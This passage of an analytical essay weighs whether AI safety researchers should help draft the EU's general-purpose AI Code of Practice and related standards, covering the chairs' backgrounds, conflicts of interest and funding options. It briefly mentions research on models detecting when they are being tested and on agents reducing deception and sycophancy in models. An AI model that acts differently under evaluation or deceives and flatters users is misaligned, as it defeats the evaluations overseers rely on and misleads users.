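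A drafter also learns which questions need an answer soon. The Code asks companies to estimate how much risk they are accepting. Campos's example was a company that puts the chance of someone using its model to kill more than a thousand people at between 1% and 10%. Companies need a method for making such estimates, and a researcher could usefully spend a year finding a better one. SaferAI was already working on such estimates for cyberattacks. Another question is whether models can tell when they are being tested. If they can, the evaluations that the Code requires could lose much of their value. A researcher who had never read the Code might still study this, but a drafter would know which of its clauses depend on the answer.

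Drafting also puts chairs in contact with AI companies. According to Campos, all the Western developers of frontier models took part in the process. An academic who wants to know how such a company runs its tests would normally have to rely on what it publishes or on a friend who works there, but a chair could ask in a workshop. The confidentiality declaration limits how useful this is for research. Chairs can use what they heard to choose better research questions, but they can't put it in a paper. Ordinary participants had less access, though the Commission undertook to share the minutes of the provider workshops with them.

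Radauer and colleagues tried to measure such gains through interviews with EU-funded research projects. Of the projects that worked with a standards body, 87% were satisfied with the collaboration, but only half had any follow-up to their standards work. Satisfaction is a weak measure, since people seldom say their own project wasn't worthwhile.

These gains go mostly to people whose research is already close to what the rules cover. For someone who designs evaluations or studies how companies manage risk, the gains could plausibly make up for much of the time spent drafting. A researcher trying to work out what happens inside a neural network would get much less from ten months of discussing matters such as who should sign a risk report.

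### When AI does some of the research

All these comparisons assume that research stops when the researcher leaves, which is becoming less true. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

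If AI agents can test methods for reducing sycophancy overnight, and their best ideas are better than a person's, one could conclude that a researcher who did that kind of work now gives up less by spending a week on a standard. Governments and committees still want a person they can question and hold responsible. On this view, people should move towards work that agents cannot take over, such as drafting.

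A researcher who used to run one experiment at a time can now direct twenty agents, so an hour of that person's attention produces far more research than it did in 2024. It is therefore also reasonable to conclude that taking the researcher away for ten months would lose more research than it used to, unless the agents can work without anyone telling them which problems are worthwhile.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure models' judgement about research with a test called *TASTE*. Models had to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. In Sarah Wang's rerun that November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Models have apparently not improved at this task this year, although they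 have at many others.

The test used only 92 pairs, so someone guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25. The labels also record which proposal experts preferred, not which led to a better result, so a model that disagrees with the experts might occasionally be right. Still, the two results together suggest that agents are good at solving a problem once somebody has defined it and found a way to measure progress, but poor at choosing between problems. Drafting therefore now takes less away from research when the drafters are people who mostly solved well-defined problems, and more when they have unusually good judgement about what to work on.

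Drafting also needs good judgement. An agent can sort 354 comments by subject in minutes, find two clauses that contradict each other, and suggest five ways to word a definition, which would have saved the chairs a lot of time. But somebody still has to decide whether a company's objection to a test is sincere and which definitions a clever lawyer could get around. If AI takes over the routine parts of both jobs, the hours in the table above would fall, and the remaining hours would be the most valuable.

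The first review of the Code is due by summer 2027, and a researcher who misses it may have to wait two years for the next one. Much research can wait. If AI agents would produce the same result in 2028, a researcher who spends 2027 on drafting delays it by only a year. This is a strong argument for drafting now, but it does not apply to research on whether agents' safety results are trustworthy. That work has to be done before anyone relies on agents for safety research, and delaying it by a year could do far more harm than a poorly worded clause.

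## Which researchers are best placed to draft

The nine people who wrote the Code's safety chapter had very different careers. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives their biographies. Yoshua Bengio had won the Turing Award, while Nitarshan Rajkumar and Anka Reuel were doctoral candidates. Marta Ziosi was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, and Matthias Samwald was an associate professor at a medical university in Vienna. Daniel Privitera ran a policy non-profit in Berlin. Alexander Zacherl was an independent systems designer who had worked at DeepMind. The other two were Markus Anderljung and Marietje Schaake.

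Four of the nine had worked in government or parliament. Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute while advising a minister, and Zacherl helped build its technical team. Anderljung worked on loan to the UK Cabinet Office, and Schaake spent ten years in the European Parliament.

None of the nine safety chairs was a lawyer, although they were interpreting a law. The only lawyers among the 13 chairs were two professors who worked on copyright. The safety chairs therefore depended on the AI Office for legal advice, which probably gave the Office more influence over them than if they had had their own lawyer.

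Eight of the 13 chairs held posts at institutions outside the EU, three of them at Stanford. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, this prompted a debate about foreign influence on EU rules. However, the Commission listed five of the eight as coming from EU countries.

### Why so many were academics

Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* described the chairs as a group of academics, and most of them did work or study at universities. Zacherl, Rajkumar and Nuria Oliver, who co-chaired the transparency and copyright group, had also worked in industry, and the chairs could question developers at the provider workshops. This helps answer the objection that academics know too little about running an AI company, and may ask for a test that takes three months when a company updates its model every six weeks.

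The European AI Office accepted applications only from academics and other independent experts, and required them to have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. This ruled out many of the people with recent experience of testing the most capable models, because they work for the companies that build them.

The case for independent chairs draws on the EU's 2018 code of practice on disinformation. Technology companies agreed that code, and many reviewers thought the companies had committed to the minimum. The Commission later pressed them to accept an independent academic as chair. Before the new code's chairs were appointed, Zenner and Kutterer argued in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* that the AI Office had learned from this, and that independent chairs would be crucial to the new code's credibility. They also thought that internationally known experts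 would make the code easier for non-EU companies to accept.

Zenner and Kutterer asked for academics who combined expertise in general-purpose models with practical experience of running committees. Zenner headed the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament. Kroet reports in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that Voss and two members from other parties asked the Commission in September 2024 how it was choosing the chairs, and had received no answer by the day it named them.

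### What a person adds to a seat

The AI Office judged applicants on expertise, on their ability to run the process and on independence. It had no reason to ask what research they would give up. A researcher deciding whether to apply does have to ask that, and also who would take the seat otherwise. The comparison can be written as:

net value = (text with the researcher − text with the replacement) − (researcher's research − replacement's research)

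Suppose, on an invented scale, that an evaluator would draft a text worth 10, and the researcher who would otherwise draft it would produce one worth 7. Over the same months, the evaluator's research would be worth 6 and the replacement's 4. If the evaluator drafts, the text improves by 3, and the net loss of research is only 2 because the replacement can keep doing research. The net value is (10 − 7) − (6 − 4) = 1, so the evaluator should accept. An evaluator who forgot to count the replacement's research would calculate 3 − 6 = −3 and decline.

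Nobody can measure these values on one scale, but we can judge what they depend on. A drafter needs expertise in the subject of the clauses being drafted, since someone who understands neural networks well may know nothing about reporting incidents. Skill in wording and procedure also matters, especially in committees. One member of JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that "the real influence is in how you say things", for instance by asking for clarification at the right moment or abstaining in a way that gets everyone else to object.

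Drafters are more likely to be heard if the other parties respect them, and others trust the result more readily if the drafters are independent of developers. Drafters also need to be able to sustain the work. The Code's tight schedule disadvantaged people who could not give it full working days, including, according to MediaLaws, single mothers and disabled people. In standards committees, the difficulty is staying involved for years. An officer in one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text.

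The last consideration is the value of the research a drafter gives up, which depends on how good it is, whether colleagues can continue it, and whether it would still be useful a year later.

A competent researcher may add more to an obscure standard than a brilliant one would add to a famous code, because the competent researcher may be harder to replace. If a researcher had turned down a role as chair of the Code, another independent expert with a similar CV would probably have taken it. If a researcher turns down a seat on a standards committee where five people write, the seat may stay empty, or a company may supply its own internal policy instead. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and that those who already have a policy "can set the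 frame".

### Five candidates for the pen

The five people below are invented. Each has an offer to help write a text on the most capable models, and would have to spend about as much time on it as a chair spent on the Code.

A doctoral student in interpretability should decline a drafting role. The student knows how to look for concepts inside a neural network, but few clauses depend on that skill, and ten months away from research could delay the thesis by a year. Being early in a career is not reason enough to decline, since two doctoral candidates, Reuel and Rajkumar, helped to write the safety chapter. But Reuel researched technical AI governance, and Rajkumar had already advised a government minister. A student without similar experience would spend the first few months learning what other applicants already know.

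The decision is much harder for an evaluator who tests whether models could help someone make a pathogen. This person can tell whether a clause would catch a dangerous model, but drafting may take time from the research that the clause relies on. The evaluator should accept if the job is to write the section on evaluations and nobody else in the group has run one. If another experienced evaluator is available, the one with the less urgent experiments should go. A three-year seat on JTC 21 would be a poor use of the evaluator's time, because its standards are for uses such as hiring.

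Drafting is usually a good use of time for a governance researcher who knows standards procedure. The work is close to their research and may lead to papers. They may also be the only person on a committee who is both independent and able to follow the procedure. The main danger is that they accept a test that sounds rigorous but doesn't work, though a few phone calls to evaluators would prevent most such mistakes.

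A famous senior scientist should agree to chair the drafting if companies and governments would otherwise take the text less seriously, and if others can do much of the writing. The effect on the scientist's research is hard to predict. It will be small if the laboratory can run without its director for a few months, but it could be large if twenty people are waiting for the director's decisions. The scientist should refuse an ordinary committee seat, because fame does little to help resolve hundreds of comments on a draft.

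The safety lead at an AI developer should decline to draft, despite probably knowing more than the other four about how a test works in practice, including how long it takes and how staff get around it. Even a very fair safety lead may find a rule reasonable because their own company already follows it, and outsiders would have no way to tell. An independent drafter can learn much of what the safety lead knows by asking. Leaving the job would also take a safety expert away from a model that many people may soon be using.

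### If the task is two days of comments

Commenting on a draft for two days takes about 16 hours. Chairing takes 25 to 60 times as long, on the earlier assumption that a chair gave 400 to 1,000 hours. Commenting therefore takes almost no time away from research. It also hardly matters who would have taken the researcher's place, because one person's comment does not stop anyone else from sending theirs. The value of commenting depends on whether the researcher knows something that the drafters would not otherwise hear.

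The doctoral student should comment on one or two clauses, even though they should not draft. If a draft would let a company cite interpretability results as evidence that its model is safe, the student can explain which results would support that claim and which would not. The safety lead should also comment, in the employer's name, because drafters need to know if a deadline is impossible and can then allow for the company's interest in saying so. The evaluator no longer has a difficult choice and should comment even when a colleague is drafting.

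The senior scientist is less suited to submitting written comments than to chairing, because a famous name helps far less among several hundred comments and an assistant may end up writing the text anyway. Half an hour with the chairs would be a better use of the scientist's time. The governance researcher could comment, but many policy organisations will make similar points, so the two days would be better spent turning evaluators' complaints into replacement wording.

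### Conflicts of interest

The EU bans the chairs of the AI Act's Code of Practice from having financial interests, but JTC 21, the committee drafting standards under the Act, has no equivalent ban. A company's employee can therefore help to write the standard that the company will have to meet. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to adopt rules like those for the European Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude the providers of AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it badly needs.

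JTC 21's work on quality management shows what can go wrong. Its editor, a Microsoft employee, also edited the international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert active in both committees, large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use the international text. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the work for more than a year before the committee agreed to go through the text line by line. The editor may have done nothing improper, since people naturally prefer to start from a text they know well.

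The same expert said that the ISO definition of risk would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit, and that nobody in SC 42 challenged it until JTC 21 examined it in the context of a law. The group does not name the expert and campaigns against corporate influence, but the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 supports the point about risk. An independent drafter can therefore improve a text by questioning an assumption that everyone from industry shares.

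Industry replies that developers know the technology best. *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an article on the industry blog Disruptive Competition Project, complained that developers of general-purpose models made up only 4% of participants in the Code. That would be about 40 of the 1,000 participants. The figure is a poor measure of influence, because developers had separate workshops. Campaign groups cited by Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* said that other participants at workshops could mostly just upvote questions with emojis. A Commission spokesperson denied that anyone had been structurally favoured.

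Developers know things that no outsider knows, but they can supply that knowledge without drafting the text. For the Code, it was sensible to let them argue at length and have somebody else write it. A committee that works by consensus has no single drafter, so it needs enough independent members to notice when several companies are defending the same interest. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a more drastic remedy from Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, who would have the Commission take charge and issue common specifications where a digital product is politically contentious. Officials would then need the same technical advice, and would have to check the interests of whoever gave it.

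Researchers who have financial ties to developers but don't work for them are harder to classify. A company may fund a doctoral student, give a laboratory free computing time, or hire an evaluator to test its models. Former employees may still own shares, and a student may hope for a job. The European AI Office asked candidates for chair to declare indirect interests as well as direct ones, which could cover most of these cases.

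Whether a researcher should draft a clause depends partly on whether the company could punish them for it. The company has little power over a researcher whose grant ended three years ago, but a good deal over one whose grant is up for renewal next spring. The second researcher should not draft the clause, though they can comment on it if they disclose the money. Evaluators can also have an interest in stricter rules. A firm that sells safety tests would gain customers from a duty to use external evaluators, so its staff should not write that clause even if they are right about it.

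The same concern applies to the people who assist the drafters. The AI Office hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS to support work on the Code. Two campaign groups objected that both consultancies had commercial interests in AI (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year the drafting began. The risk is greater when consultants summarise hundreds of comments than when they only book meetings, because their summaries can influence what the chairs notice.

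### Ways of organising and paying for the work

Unpaid posts, such as those of the Code's chairs, favour researchers whose employers will keep paying them while they do other work. The table gives rough costs for other arrangements. These are based on a cost of €100,000 to employ a researcher for a year of 1,700 hours, an illustrative round figure that would be too low for many technical specialists.

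| Arrangement | Illustrative cost per person | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time volunteer | Up to a few thousand euros a year for fees and travel | The volunteer or a willing employer |
| Full-time specialist | €100,000 a year | Companies for their own staff, the EU for four interest groups, and philanthropists for some safety organisations |
| Six-month loan to a public body | €50,000 | The researcher's employer or the public body, by agreement |
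| Grant for a committee seat, at five hours a week | €20,000 a year, including €6,000 for fees and travel | A few small funders |

Volunteers are cheap and can be very good at narrow tasks. A volunteer listing from Effective Altruism advertises remote work for the AI Standards Lab, with flexible hours and few barriers to entry. This suits someone who wants to turn one research finding into a paragraph for a standard. It is less suitable for defending the paragraph, because a volunteer with a deadline at work may miss the meeting where a company's delegate proposes to delete it. Volunteers on JTC 21 also typically pay for their own travel and hotels.

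Full-time specialists solve the problem of attendance. The EU already pays for something similar, since by law small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers each have an organisation to represent them in standards work. The European Commission gives the four organisations about €4.2 million a year in total, for standards on every subject. An average of €1.65 million goes to Small Business Standards and €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, with the rest going to ANEC and ETUC. Funding does not guarantee that an organisation will help draft AI standards, and ECOS seems to follow them without joining the technical discussions. The Commission says the grants cover most of the four organisations' costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory considers the funding often insufficient.

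Safety research is not one of the four interests, so a specialist in it needs other funding. The funder should expect to pay for at least three years, or €300,000 on the table's assumptions, because the specialist may spend the first 18 months learning the procedure. That is a lot to risk on one person, who may leave for a better-paid job in industry soon after learning it.

A short loan to a public body suits a researcher who is needed for one piece of work, such as drafting criteria for external evaluators. Six months is enough time to write guidance, and the researcher can still return to a research project afterwards. Anderljung's time at the Cabinet Office shows that such a posting can also prepare someone for later drafting. If an AI developer lends the employee and pays the salary, the conflict of interest is as serious as it would be for a chair. In that case, the public body should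 pay the salary itself and keep that person away from rules that affect the developer.

Grants for committee seats are the cheapest way to keep researchers involved for several years. At €20,000 each, 20 seats would cost €400,000 a year, slightly more than ETUC's annual grant. Roberts and Ziosi also recommend targeted training, since their interviewees rarely mentioned the standards bodies' existing courses as useful. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) told colleagues at Lund University that academics should take part much more and that any employee could get involved. Universities could start with less money by supporting committee membership, as the university's AI Lund initiative has done for the Swedish committee.

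Funding both specialists and researchers works better than funding only one group. For €200,000 a year, a funder could employ one specialist and pay for five researchers' seats on the committee. The specialist would attend every meeting and handle the procedure, while the researchers could read the drafts and say whether a proposed test would work. Two specialists would cost the same and put in more hours, but the committee would lose the researchers' direct advice.

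The simplest change for the next version of the Code would be to pay the chairs. If all 13 again worked 400 to 1,000 hours each, this would cost roughly €310,000 to €760,000. The money should come from the EU budget, not from developers. Payment could make the post possible for someone whose employer will not release them for ten months of unpaid part-time work, though it would not persuade an evaluator who cannot postpone their experiments.
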